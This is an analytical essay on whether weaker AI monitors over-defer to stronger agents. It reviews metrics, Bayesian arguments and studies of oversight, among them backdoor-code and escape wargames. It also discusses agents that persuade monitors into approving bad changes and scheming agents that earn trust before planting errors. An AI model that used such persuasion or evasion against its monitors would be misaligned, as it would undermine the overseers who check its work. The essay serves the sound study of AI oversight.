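# Do weaker AI monitors defer more to stronger agents?

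## Monitors, agents and what counts as deference

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, such as editing files, running commands and querying databases. People cannot read everything that agents do, so developers often use a second model to check the first. Suppose a large model rewrites a shop's code for retrying failed card payments, and a small model reviews the change. The small model identifies a possible bug in which the new loop might charge the customer twice after a network timeout. But the large model has attached a fluent, confident note saying that every attempt carries the same reference number and that the payment company ignores repeats. After reading the note, the small model approves the change. In fact, the code creates a new number for each attempt, and some customers are charged twice.

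An agent is a model whose answers or actions are checked by another model, the monitor. In this example, the large model is the agent and the small one is the monitor. Researchers also call a monitor a verifier when it marks solutions right or wrong, and a judge when it evaluates arguments. Although the example is invented, this arrangement is common. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examines models that decide whether code meets a requirement without running tests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user, allowing safe actions and blocking risky ones.

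Operators often use weaker models as monitors. According to *Back to Basics* (2026), nearly all methods in AI control (the study of how to get useful work out of a model that may be trying to subvert its safeguards) rely on a weaker, trusted monitor. Operators believe a trusted monitor will not work against them, usually because it is weak. *Untrusted monitoring*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of an AI so weak that people can certify its alignment directly. The essay *Untrusted monitoring is default trusted monitoring is not* concedes that the evidence for trusting a model is mostly arguments that it could not scheme very well. Cost and speed are also reasons to use a weaker monitor, since it may have to read a great deal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes that a cheap system look first and pass suspicious or unclear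 cases to more capable, expensive ones. The essay doubts the cost argument because newer models can be stronger and also cheaper and faster, as Claude Opus 4.5 is compared with Opus 4. OpenAI already uses its best models to monitor its best models.

### What the monitor reads

The payment reviewer could see the code and the note. The code is the output, which in other settings might be a final answer or a command about to run. The note is an explanation, which is text that an agent addresses to its reader to justify an output. A reasoning trace is the chain of thought that a model writes while working. It need not be addressed to anyone, although a model that has learned that monitors read its traces might begin to write them for monitors.

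Whoever builds the system decides which parts of the agent's output the monitor sees. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), agents wrote a private section of thinking followed by an argument, and the judge saw only the argument. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's prose, because its engineers worry that the agent could talk the monitor into a bad decision. Under that rule, a payment reviewer would have seen the code but not the agent's note about it.

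Many monitors also write a chain of thought before their verdict, and an experimenter can read it for signs of why the monitor approved. This evidence is useful but can be incomplete. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that judges' rationales often leave out cues that influenced their verdicts.

### Three reasons for a wrong approval

A monitor may pass a bad output because it cannot detect the error. The small model might not understand what the reference numbers are for, or the line that creates them might be in a file it was not given. The monitor may also detect a problem but be persuaded by an argument that there is none, which is probably what happened in the payment case. Or it may approve the code because a larger model wrote it, in which case it would have approved with a different note or no note.

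A monitor defers when it accepts an output because of who produced it or how it is argued, beyond what its own check supports. Being persuaded and giving way both count as deference, but failing to see the error does not. A monitor can also let the author tell it where to look without deferring, as long as it checks for itself. If the note had pointed to a particular line, and the reviewer had looked there and found the same number reused, its approval would have rested on evidence.

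An experimenter can in principle separate these reasons by changing the named author while keeping the text fixed, which isolates the source's effect on the verdict, or by changing the argument while keeping the name, which isolates the argument's effect. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) takes the first approach, varying the source's credibility while using conflicting facts chosen to be equally plausible. In practice the two effects are harder to separate. *BiasScope* (2026) defines authority bias to include both reliance on celebrities or institutions and reliance on phrases such as "studies show", which are part of the text but work by suggesting that someone knowledgeable stands behind it. The confident tone of the payment note works the same way.

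Deference can look like a failure to detect a bug, because a monitor that expects the author to be right may stop searching early and miss it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by running a judge with tools on the same piece of work with and without a false note that a domain expert has already reached a verdict. It runs each version three times and takes the majority verdict, so that ordinary variation between runs is not mistaken for an effect. Other models then compare the two versions and classify the reversals. In over-trust, the judge investigates as before and reaches the right conclusion, then reverses it to match the note. In under-investigation, it searches less and stops at the first sign that supports the note. In hallucination, it makes up evidence or a requirement. Only over-trust looks like deference, but the note was the only difference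 between the two versions, so a shortened search can also result from deference. The supposed expert was a reviewer, not the agent under review, so whether an agent's own standing has the same effect needs separate evidence.

Deference is sometimes justified. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) draws on the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, who distinguish treating an expert's word as evidence to weigh from letting it replace one's own reasoning. They consider replacement proper when the expertise is genuine. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) similarly suggests that a weaker model may have rational grounds to yield to a more capable one, whatever rank the prompt assigns to either. Deference becomes excessive when it goes beyond what the agent's reliability and the harm a mistake would cause can justify. *The Silent Judge* sets a stricter standard, that a faithful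 judge's verdict should not depend on who wrote the response. That seems right for a judge able to check everything, but a monitor that cannot do so can become less accurate by ignoring the author's record.

Sycophancy is different from deference to an agent, though the two are probably related. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user it works for, while an agent is what the monitor is supposed to check. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) distinguishes conformity to other sources from sycophancy towards a user, but notes that both respond to social cues and cues of credibility. Training that reduces one may not reduce the other. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) points out that the training data known to reduce sycophancy deals with pressure from humans, not from peer models.

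Even deference to a peer can have more than one trigger. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) separates informational influence, where a model follows others because they may know something, from normative influence, where it goes along with the group. In one task, the model chooses which fruit to display in a room. Some prompts state that the model's colleagues have seen the room and recorded the wall colour and lighting, while others state that they have not seen it. A further prompt adds that the model will keep working with these colleagues after the meeting. A monitor that defers only to sources in a position to know behaves much more sensibly than one that defers to teammates in general.

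### Counting wrong approvals

A monitor that rejects everything never defers, but it also rejects every correct output, so researchers measure two kinds of success. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the true positive rate (TPR) as the share of correct outputs that the monitor accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) as the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the monitor accepts, or one minus the TNR. The invented counts below show one monitor reviewing 200 changes from a weaker agent and 200 from a stronger one.

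| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct changes, and how many the monitor accepts | 160, accepts 144 | 190, accepts 171 |
| Wrong changes, and how many the monitor accepts | 40, accepts 10 | 10, accepts 5 |
| TPR | 90% | 90% |
| TNR | 75% | 50% |
| False acceptance rate | 25% | 50% |
| Share of all changes accepted | 77% | 88% |

The monitor accepts more of the stronger agent's work overall, but it would do so even if it treated both agents identically, because more of the stronger agent's work is correct. A rising acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of deference. The false acceptance rate is a more useful measure, and it doubles. However, the number of bugs the monitor misses falls from ten to five, which an operator might reasonably care about more. The table doesn't show why the false acceptance rate doubled. The stronger agent's remaining bugs may be subtler,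 its notes may be better written, or its name may be more impressive.

Zhou and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, which here drops from 82.5% to 70%. A monitor that approves everything gets only 50% on this measure, even when most of the work is correct. Labels vary between fields. Anthropic's engineers count a dangerous action as the positive case, so their false-negative rate is the same as the false acceptance rate.

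Some errors lie beyond any monitor. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, applies a classical bound to monitors that read the record of a single run:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

TV is the total variation distance between the records that good runs leave and the records that bad runs leave. It ranges from 0, where the two are indistinguishable, to 1, where they never overlap. Suppose an assistant should tell a customer her delivery address but gives her another customer's. One address looks much like another, so TV is 0 and the best possible monitor does no better than chance. If the assistant gives a blood type instead, TV is 1, and anyone who knows what an address looks like can catch the error.

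Xu then divides a monitor's shortfall from a perfect score into three parts: one that no monitor could avoid, one due to knowledge the monitor lacks, and one due to signal it could have used but did not. Any deference falls in the third part, but so do other failures. In Xu's tests, nobody argues for the wrong address, yet monitors still miss visible errors, many of which they catch once the prompt names what to check. Missing a visible error therefore does not by itself prove that the monitor deferred.

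### How large is the gap?

The capability gap is the difference in ability between agent and monitor, which researchers measure in four ways. Benchmark scores are the easiest to find because developers publish them, but a general score may be a poor guide to ability on the task at hand. Pass rates avoid this because researchers give both models the same problems. Zhou and colleagues sample 64 answers per problem from each model and calculate the fraction that are correct. They rate a verifier by having it solve the problems itself. If an agent solves 90% of the problems and its monitor solves 60%, the gap is 30 percentage points.

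An average like that can hide problems on which the monitor outperforms the agent. It also measures the ability to solve problems, while the monitor's job is to check solutions, which is sometimes far easier. For example, it is hard to find the prime factors of a large number but easy to confirm them by multiplying them together.

Elo-style ratings, which come from chess, rank players by how often they beat one another. Kenton and colleagues had models debate in pairs, let a judge pick the winners, and computed ratings from the results. Such a rating measures skill at convincing that judge. This makes it an awkward measure for a study of deference, because a model will look stronger if the judge is already inclined to believe it. This may have happened in their data. Judges from Google's Gemini family gave GPT-3.5 lower ratings than its known abilities would suggest, and Kenton and colleagues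 speculate that the judges preferred arguments from their own family.

Size within a model family is the cleanest measure of strength, because models from one family tend to share much of their training and so differ in fewer other ways. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, use Qwen2.5 at 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters. But parameter counts are not comparable across families or generations, and a tenfold difference in size need not mean a similar difference in skill on a given task.

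The four measures can therefore give different gaps between the same two models, or even rank them in a different order. Experimenters can also put a monitor at a disadvantage to an equally skilled agent by withholding information from it. In some of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, the agents can read a source article but the judge cannot. The judge then has to rely on what the agents tell it, however capable it is, so its reliance is weak evidence of how it would treat a stronger model when both have the same facts.

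### Direct judging, consultancy and debate

In direct judging, the judge answers the question without any argument from an agent, and its score is the baseline.

In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge can question it before deciding. Kenton and colleagues run each question twice, assigning the consultant the correct answer once and the wrong answer once. In a variant called open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would choose.

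In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, usually over several rounds, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a side. Proponents hope that each debater will expose flaws in the other's case that a weaker judge would not have found alone.

Comparing a judge's answers with and without a consultant helps to separate inability from persuasion. If a judge reliably gets a question right alone, then gets it wrong after a consultant argues for the wrong answer, the argument persuaded it. Weak judges often get difficult questions wrong both times, and the comparison then doesn't show whether inability or persuasion caused the second error.

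## How much a weaker monitor should defer

Suppose the large model's changes to the payment code are correct 95% of the time, and the small model that reviews them reaches the right verdict 70% of the time. Out of 1,000 changes, 950 will be correct, and the reviewer will mistakenly object to 30% of those, or 285. The other 50 will be wrong, and it will rightly object to 70% of those, or 35. So it objects 320 times, and in 285 of those cases (89%) the large model was right. Given both accuracy rates, a reviewer that objects to a change should treat an error in its own review as more likely than an error in the code.

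Bayes' rule gives the general result. Let p be the probability that the agent's output is right and q the probability that the monitor's check is right. Assume their errors are independent, so that the check is as accurate on wrong outputs as on correct ones. When the check comes back "wrong", the chance that the agent is right after all is

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

With q = 0.70, the formula gives 0.89 for an agent with p = 0.95 and 0.39 for an agent with p = 0.60. The monitor should therefore trust the 95% agent over its own check, but trust its own check over the 60% agent. The choice switches at p = q, where the formula gives exactly one half. Some deference to a stronger agent is therefore correct.

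A capability gap does not directly determine p and q, since a weak solver may be a good checker. Also, q is an average over checks of very different quality, so a sensible monitor would defer to a strong agent when it only suspects an error, but not when it has demonstrated one. If the reviewer ran the code and watched it charge a test card twice, that check might be 99% reliable, and the chance that the agent is right would fall from 95% to 16%.

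Under this rule, a monitor's false acceptance rate can rise with the agent's accuracy without any excess deference. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an ideal monitor with q = 0.70 follows its own check against the 60% agent and accepts 30% of the wrong outputs. Against the 95% agent, it accepts every output whatever its check shows, so the check is worthless and its false acceptance rate is 100%.

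### When a missed error costs more than a false alarm

Operators rarely consider the two mistakes equally bad. A false alarm wastes some of a developer's time, while a missed error may charge thousands of customers twice. When the reviewer objects to a change from the 95% agent, the odds that the change is fine are 285 to 35, or about 8.1 to 1. The reviewer should still reject the change if a missed error is more than about 8.1 times as bad as a false alarm.

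The same arithmetic applies when the reviewer finds nothing wrong. It passes 680 of the 1,000 changes, of which 665 are correct and 15 are not, so the odds are about 44 to 1. If a missed error costs more than 44 times a false alarm, the reviewer's approval isn't good enough either, and the operator needs a better check. The monitor's verdict should decide the matter only between those two ratios. For a monitor with q = 0.70, the range moves with the agent:

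| How often the agent is right | Chance it is right after the check comes back "wrong" | The check should decide when a missed error costs between |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 0.64 and 3.5 false alarms |
| 70% | 50% | 1 and 5.4 false alarms |
| 95% | 89% | 8.1 and 44 false alarms |
| 99% | 98% | 42 and 231 false alarms |

So as the agent improves, the same monitor is worth listening to only at higher stakes.

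A monitor can let a stronger agent's word replace its own reasoning or weigh that word as evidence, and the choice can change its decision. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) favors weighing for people who consult a very reliable AI system, partly because it explains why mistrust is justified when the conditions for reliability fail. Suppose a monitor's check raises an objection to a change made by the 95% agent. If the agent's record replaces the check, the odds that the change is correct stay at 19 to 1. If the monitor weighs both, the odds fall to 8.1 to 1. When a missed error is as bad as ten false alarms, a monitor that relies on the record alone accepts the change, while one that weighs both rejects it.

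Excess deference can be measured as the expected loss from accepting an output minus the expected loss from the best decision available on the same information. Suppose a missed error is as bad as 20 false alarms and the reviewer has objected to a change from the 95% agent. The expected loss is 2.2 false alarms from accepting the change and 0.9 from rejecting it, so a reviewer that accepts it shows excess deference of 1.3 false alarms. If a missed error were only as bad as five false alarms, the expected loss would be 0.5 from accepting and 0.9 from rejecting, so a reviewer that rejected the change would be deferring too little.

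Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, use a measure of this kind, called regret, in 324 invented scenarios where a model must decide whether to rely on, check or help an imperfect partner. Because they specify every probability and loss, they can calculate exactly which policy has the lowest expected loss, including its effects on later decisions, and compare the model's choices with it. Outside such a benchmark, someone has to estimate p, and the estimate can be badly wrong.

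### Why a good record may not carry over

The usual way to estimate p is from a track record. *Expert deference as a belief revision schema* (Roussos, 2020) explains the reasoning for forecasters. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she calls 30% likely happen 30% of the time, so someone who knows she is calibrated can give the next event she calls 30% likely a 30% chance. This assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, a software change alters a partner's performance on only one type of job, so its results on another type can't be used to predict how it will now do on the first.

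An agent's average ability can mislead in the same way. In a cascade, a small model answers easy queries and passes the rest to a large one. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows that the small model's uncertainty is an imperfect reason to pass a query on, because the large model also does no better than chance on some queries and does worse than the small one on others. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) likewise bases the decision to defer on the expert's comparative advantage in each case. A monitor that is unsure about a check needs to know how good the agent is at that kind of task, which a high benchmark score may not reveal.

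An agent with a reason to mislead creates a worse problem, because it would do ordinary work well to earn the trust it needs later. If an honest agent and a scheming one would both get 95% of ordinary tasks right, the reviewer can't tell them apart by their records on those tasks, however long the records are. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has deliberately planted an error in this change. Then p falls from 0.95 to 0.855. After an objection, the chance that the change is fine falls from 89% to 72%, and the reviewer should reject it if accepting a bad change is more than 2.5 times as harmful as rejecting a good one, rather than 8.1 times. These results depend heavily on the 10% figure, which is hard to estimate from ordinary performance. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) makes a related criticism of economic models of delegation,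 which assume that the person delegating knows the agent's bias.

In the extreme case, an agent could be like the "anti-expert" in *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021). In the paper's toy example, there are two possibilities, and this adviser always gives 80% probability to the false one. The paper defines deferring to someone as preferring to make any decision using that person's opinions instead of one's own, which nobody who understood the anti-expert would do. It also allows for deference on some questions and not others, as when someone trusts a weather forecaster about rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas. A monitor could likewise defer to an agent about how a payment library works but not about whether the agent should have the production passwords.

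### When the two models make the same mistakes

The rule assumed that the monitor is as likely to catch a bad output as to recognise a good one. If the monitor and the agent misunderstand the same things, the monitor will tend to miss the agent's errors. For example, a monitor that is right 70% of the time overall might catch only 15 of the 95% agent's 50 wrong changes, instead of 35. To keep the same overall accuracy, it would have to object to 265 of the 950 correct changes. About 95% of its objections would then be mistaken, almost the same share as if it objected at random.

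A reviewer that accounted for this would defer even more readily, because its objections carry almost no information. Its approvals also carry little, since 4.9% of the changes it passes are wrong when errors are shared, compared with 2.2% when errors are independent and 5% with no reviewer at all. The right response to shared errors is therefore a different reviewer, because changing how much this one defers wouldn't help much. Two models from one family probably share more blind spots than two from different families. This complicates experiments that measure strength by size within a family, because using one family isolates the difference in strength but may also make the errors correlated.

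Something similar can happen without shared training. If a stronger agent's remaining mistakes are subtler, the monitor catches fewer of them, so its objections are weaker evidence that the agent is wrong. The agent also has a better record. Both changes give a rational monitor more reason to accept the agent's work.

### More evidence or better reasoning

The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes a source that has more evidence from a source that reasons better about the evidence. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, draws much the same line with a weather forecaster, to whom he defers in two respects, her information and her judgment. If she is drunk, her information may be excellent but her judgment is not. If he has been secretly seeding the clouds, her judgment may be excellent but she lacks a crucial fact. She might then put the chance of rain at 5%, and he should adopt the opinion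 she would have if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom one treats this way a guru, and writes the principle as

P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

where H is the claim, P′ is the adviser's set of probabilities and X is whatever one knows that the adviser doesn't.

A stronger agent is one that reasons better, and it keeps that advantage when both models read the same files. Agents often have more evidence too, because they have opened the files and run the tests, but that comes from their role, and an operator can remove much of it by giving the monitor the logs. The monitor may also have information the agent lacks. For example, if it has been told that the payment company stopped ignoring repeated charges last night, it should estimate what the agent would conclude given that fact, and give little weight to the agent's original confidence.

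A monitor can rationally defer to an agent that reasons better, even though the agent's opinion adds no new facts. In a case from the essay *Assessing the evidence differently*, one person is 90% confident that a patient called Alice has a disorder, and another is about 10% confident. The second person should become more confident on learning the first person's figure, although it isn't further evidence about Alice. The size of the increase depends on how likely the first person is to be the better assessor.

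*Argument Screens Off Authority* pulls in the other direction. It holds that once someone knows the argument for a claim, the fact that an expert made it adds nothing:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

This is right for a reader who can evaluate the whole argument. But a weak monitor that finds no flaw in a long proof may have missed one it can't detect, so the author's record is still relevant evidence. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* considers laypeople choosing between experts who disagree, and calls it extremely unpromising for them to assess the issue themselves. Checking is often easier for a monitor than for a layperson, for example when the monitor can run the code.

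Even a very good source rarely deserves complete deference. Elga says that if his forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she was crazy. The content of an output is evidence about its author's reliability, so if a change from the 95% agent would delete the customer database, the monitor should doubt that the 95% figure still applies to that change.

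### Separating the gap from the two levels

An experimenter who wants to know whether deference grows with the capability gap faces a problem before collecting any data. The gap is the agent's strength minus the monitor's, so the two strengths already determine it. Let A be the agent's strength and M the monitor's, and suppose that the false acceptance rate follows a linear model:

rate = a + bA + cM + d(A − M)

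Here b and c are the effects of the two levels, and d is the effect of the gap. Collecting terms gives

rate = a + (b + d)A + (c − d)M

The data determine b + d and c − d, but not d itself. Suppose the rate rises by 3 points for each step in the agent's strength and falls by 2 for each step in the monitor's. It could be that stronger agents make subtler errors, stronger monitors catch more of them, and the gap has no effect of its own (b = 3, c = −2, d = 0). Another possibility is that the gap adds 2 points per step and the monitor's own level has no effect (b = 1, c = 0, d = 2). Both explanations predict the same rate for every pair of models, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. Plotting the rate against the gap alone assumes that b and c are zero.

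Only an interaction or a non-linearity can separate the effect of the capability gap from the effects of the monitor's and agent's individual levels. In an interaction, the effect of a stronger agent depends on which monitor is checking it. For example, if a weak monitor accepts 30% of a weak agent's errors and 60% of a strong agent's, while a strong monitor accepts 15% and 20%, the increase is 30 points for the weak monitor and 5 for the strong one. A model that only adds the effects of the two levels can't produce that difference. An interaction that appears on only one scale is weak evidence, though, because the choice of scale can create it. Increases from 30% to 50% and from 15% to 35% are equal in percentage points, but the odds of acceptance multiply by 2.3 in the first case and 3.1 in the second.

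Under the Bayesian rule, an ideal monitor that treats both kinds of error as equally bad switches from following its check to accepting everything when p passes q. This step should come at p = 0.70 for a monitor with q = 0.70 and at p = 0.85 for one with q = 0.85. If a step in the data moved with the monitor in this way, the models' relative ability would explain it much better than either model's ability alone. Even then, the deference the step shows might be justified.

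An adequate experiment would pair each of several monitors with each of several agents, so that the same gap in strength between monitor and agent occurs at different levels of strength. It would first record each monitor's verdict on each output with the agent's name and explanation removed. It would then vary the name and the explanation separately while keeping the output, including its error, the same.

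To tell whether the deference is excessive, the experimenter must also state the agent's true record on that kind of task and how harmful each mistake would be, or at least know what the monitor has been told about them. The mix must include correct outputs so that the experimenter can report the TPR as well. Some pairs should combine an agent and a monitor from different model families, to show how much of the result comes from shared blind spots.

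### Oversight as a contest between rated players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, offer the most explicit model of how oversight depends on the strength of both sides. They treat oversight as a game that either the agent or the monitor wins, and give every language model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. If the monitor's rating is G and the agent's is H, the monitor wins with probability

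1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a monitor rated 400 points below the agent wins about 9% of the time.

They then relate each game rating to general capability with a line in three pieces. The rating is flat while a model isn't capable enough to play the game, then rises in a straight line, and goes flat again once the model plays as well as the game allows. They tested this shape on a counting game in which players add between one and four to a running total and race to reach 21. The models wrote programs to play it, and their ratings showed all three pieces.

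For general capability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, which reflect human preferences between models' answers. Their 14 models ran from Llama 3.2 3B at 1103 to ChatGPT-4o at 1377. The four oversight games were:

- Mafia, in which five villagers (the monitors) try to identify one secret killer (the agent) by discussion and vote.
- Debate, over three rounds, with the judge as the monitor and the debaters as the agents.
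- Backdoor Code, in which the agent hides a fault in a working program and the monitor inspects it.
- Wargames, in which an AI role-plays an escape from a fictional company, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates and decides whether it got out.

| Game | Agent's rating as its general capability rises | Monitor's rating as its general capability rises | Calculated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
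|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Flat | Rises | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises steeply | Rises slightly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Mostly flat | Rises | 9.4% |

The debate curves come from a set of questions about common misconceptions, and on one of the three other question sets both sides' curves were mostly flat. The Wargames result is also less certain than the table suggests, because the team's online summary, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, describes the agents' ratings as rising too, though more slowly than the monitors'.

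The success rates need more caution than the curves. They describe nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee the next, and so on up to the target. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and Engels and colleagues choose the number of steps that gives the highest overall chance of success. They calculated the rates from the fitted lines, assuming that no rating levels off. The tested models span only 274 points, so a 400-point gap is larger than any they observed. Debate's 51.7% is also only 1.7 percentage points above what a judge would score by guessing.

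The model also shows why it is hard to separate the effect of the capability gap from the effects of the monitor's and agent's capability levels. On the sloping parts of the curves, the log odds that the monitor wins equal a constant plus a multiple of the monitor's capability minus a multiple of the agent's. If the two multiples were equal, success would depend only on the gap. They differ in all four games, so the same gap gives different results at different levels. The equation has no separate term for the gap, so a good fit is not evidence that monitors treat stronger agents differently.

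These ratings measure whether oversight succeeds, and a monitor can lose without deferring. In Backdoor Code, the clearest example, Engels and colleagues remove all comments from the program before the monitor reads it, so the agent can't persuade the monitor with an explanation. An agent also loses if its altered program fails the original tests or its backdoor doesn't work, regardless of the monitor's judgment. Stronger agents did better mainly because they produced more working backdoors. Those working backdoors were no more likely to get past the monitor than the ones weaker agents wrote.

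## Grids that pair weak and strong checkers with weak and strong agents

Zhou and colleagues had 15 models of many different strengths solve the same problems, then had every model check solutions from all 15, including its own, which makes 225 monitor-agent pairs. Fourteen are open-source, have between 2 and 72 billion parameters, and belong to the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The fifteenth is OpenAI's GPT-4o.

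The test included 2,347 mathematics problems (from school exercises to competition questions), 1,196 college-level knowledge questions, and 901 questions that tested reasoning in ordinary language. Each had a known answer, which the verifier never saw. The verifier read the problem and one complete solution, wrote out its reasoning, and then judged the solution correct or incorrect.

Comparing raw false acceptance rates would be unfair, because strong models fail mostly on hard problems while weak models also fail on easy ones. To calculate the TNR, Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only the problems on which all 15 models had produced at least one wrong solution in 64 attempts. For each problem, they picked one wrong solution per model at random, and they averaged the results over eight such picks. They treated correct solutions the same way for the TPR. Each model thus contributed the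 same number of errors on the same problems. The errors still aren't fully comparable, since a strong model might make a mistake once in 64 attempts on a problem that a weak model nearly always gets wrong.

The TPR was mostly above 0.7 and approached 1 for the strongest agents, but the TNR fell steeply as agents got stronger. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics, it accepted 32% of Llama-3.1-8B's incorrect solutions and 83% of Qwen3-32B's (TNRs of 0.68 and 0.17). The TNR declined in all three subjects and for nearly all verifiers. In mathematics, it also declined with the much larger Qwen3-235B and with two other prompts, one of which told the verifier to solve the problem first. Since changing the agent's strength also changes the gap between agent and verifier, the decline alone can't show whether the gap matters or only the agent's strength.

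Deference to a famous name can't explain the decline, because the prompt calls the author only "an AI assistant". A verifier might still defer if the style suggests that a strong model wrote the solution. It might also miss the error, or be persuaded by the solution's argument. The grid can't separate missing the error from being persuaded, because a written solution is both the output being checked and the argument for accepting it.

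### Why a stronger agent's errors are harder to catch

Zhou and colleagues think weak agents make errors that are easy to see. In one of their examples, Llama-3.1-8B calculates the chance that two numbers, each chosen at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. It correctly works out that the sum is odd when exactly one number is 2, but later counts that case as even, gets a probability of 1, and concludes that an odd sum is impossible. A reader who couldn't solve the problem might still notice the contradiction. A strong agent is more likely to overlook a case at the start and then reason consistently from there, so nothing later in the solution reveals the mistake.

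They tested this explanation by having GPT-4.1-mini, which wasn't one of the 15 models, check 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual mistakes, and missing final answers. The stronger the agent, the smaller the share of its wrong solutions that contained such errors.

This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because surface errors and detection could decline together without one causing the other. GPT-4.1-mini is also a kind of monitor, so if strong agents write well enough to hide a contradiction from the verifiers, they may hide it from GPT-4.1-mini too. A better test would use only wrong solutions without surface errors and check whether verifiers still accept more of those written by strong agents.

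Zhou and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by the 15 models' average success rate on it. As problems get harder, verifiers accept fewer correct solutions, but the rate at which they reject incorrect ones (the TNR) shows no consistent trend. They probably accept fewer correct solutions because they often work out their own answer and compare. When Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered 1/3 to a puzzle about drawing coloured balls from bags, GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and marked the solution wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a mistake in its own working.

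This is the opposite of excess deference. A weak monitor defers too little if it trusts its own answer over a much better solver's and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Comparing answers can also let errors through. On a question with three options, a verifier that always picks a wrong option will reject every correct answer and accept about half of the wrong answers because they match its own.

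### A constant standard can look like growing leniency

A monitor can apply the same standard to every agent and still produce the figures for Qwen2.5-72B. Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no decisions, assumes that the monitor accepts any solution that seems plausible enough to pass a threshold. Suppose plausibility is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 2 for correct solutions and 0 for a weak agent's errors. With a threshold of 0.47, the monitor accepts 94% of the correct solutions and 32% of the errors.

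Now suppose a stronger agent makes more plausible errors, with plausibility following N(1.42,1). The monitor keeps its threshold at 0.47 and accepts 83% of them. The acceptance rate rises because more errors exceed the threshold, not because the monitor has become more lenient.

Researchers often measure leniency with a statistic called c:

c = −½ [z(TPR) + z(false acceptance rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve, and a negative c means that the monitor leans towards accepting. In this example the threshold stays where it was, but c moves from −0.53 to −1.24, which looks like a large increase in leniency. The value changes because c measures how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between the two distributions, and that midpoint has moved from 1 to 1.71.

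Another common statistic, β, runs in the opposite direction, so lower values mean more leniency. It is the likelihood of a solution exactly at the threshold under the "correct" distribution, divided by its likelihood under the "wrong" one. A value of 1 is neutral.

| | Correct solutions accepted | Errors accepted | c | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent, threshold 0.47 | 94% | 32% | −0.53 | 0.35 |
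| Strong agent, threshold 0.47 | 94% | 83% | −1.24 | 0.49 |
| Weak agent, threshold lowered to −0.95 | 99.8% | 83% | −1.95 | 0.02 |

The monitor's threshold never changed, but it appears more lenient with the strong agent when measured by c and slightly stricter when measured by β. Neither statistic reliably measures deference when the agents differ.

The monitor in the last row really is more lenient. It accepts the same share of errors as the second monitor, but also nearly every correct solution, so a rising TPR might indicate leniency. In Zhou and colleagues' grid, the TPR rises slightly as agents get stronger, but this may be because strong agents write clearer correct solutions. Weak agents may also reach some right answers by faulty reasoning. Because solutions are marked only on the final answer, a verifier that rightly objects to that reasoning gets a lower TPR on weak agents' work.

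The example is also consistent with persuasion. An error can seem plausible because it is subtle or because the agent argues for it well, and either would raise the mean of the errors' distribution. The example shows only that a higher false acceptance rate does not imply a more lenient monitor.

### Judges trained on weaker agents' work

An experimenter can remove the threshold from the comparison by showing a judge one correct and one wrong answer and asking which is better. Under the distributions above, a judge that picks the more plausible answer would be right 92% of the time on the weak agent's answers and 66% on the strong agent's, however lenient the judge was.

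Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, used pairs of this kind to test whether a judge trained on current models will still work on future ones. Both answers in a pair came from the same agent, so a judge couldn't gain or lose by favouring stronger agents. The weak agents solved between 17% and 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems on a single attempt, and the strong agents solved between 42% and 50%. The team trained three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, using three methods each.

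All nine judges trained on weak agents' answers did worse on strong agents' answers than on weak agents' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on strong agents' answers instead improved accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

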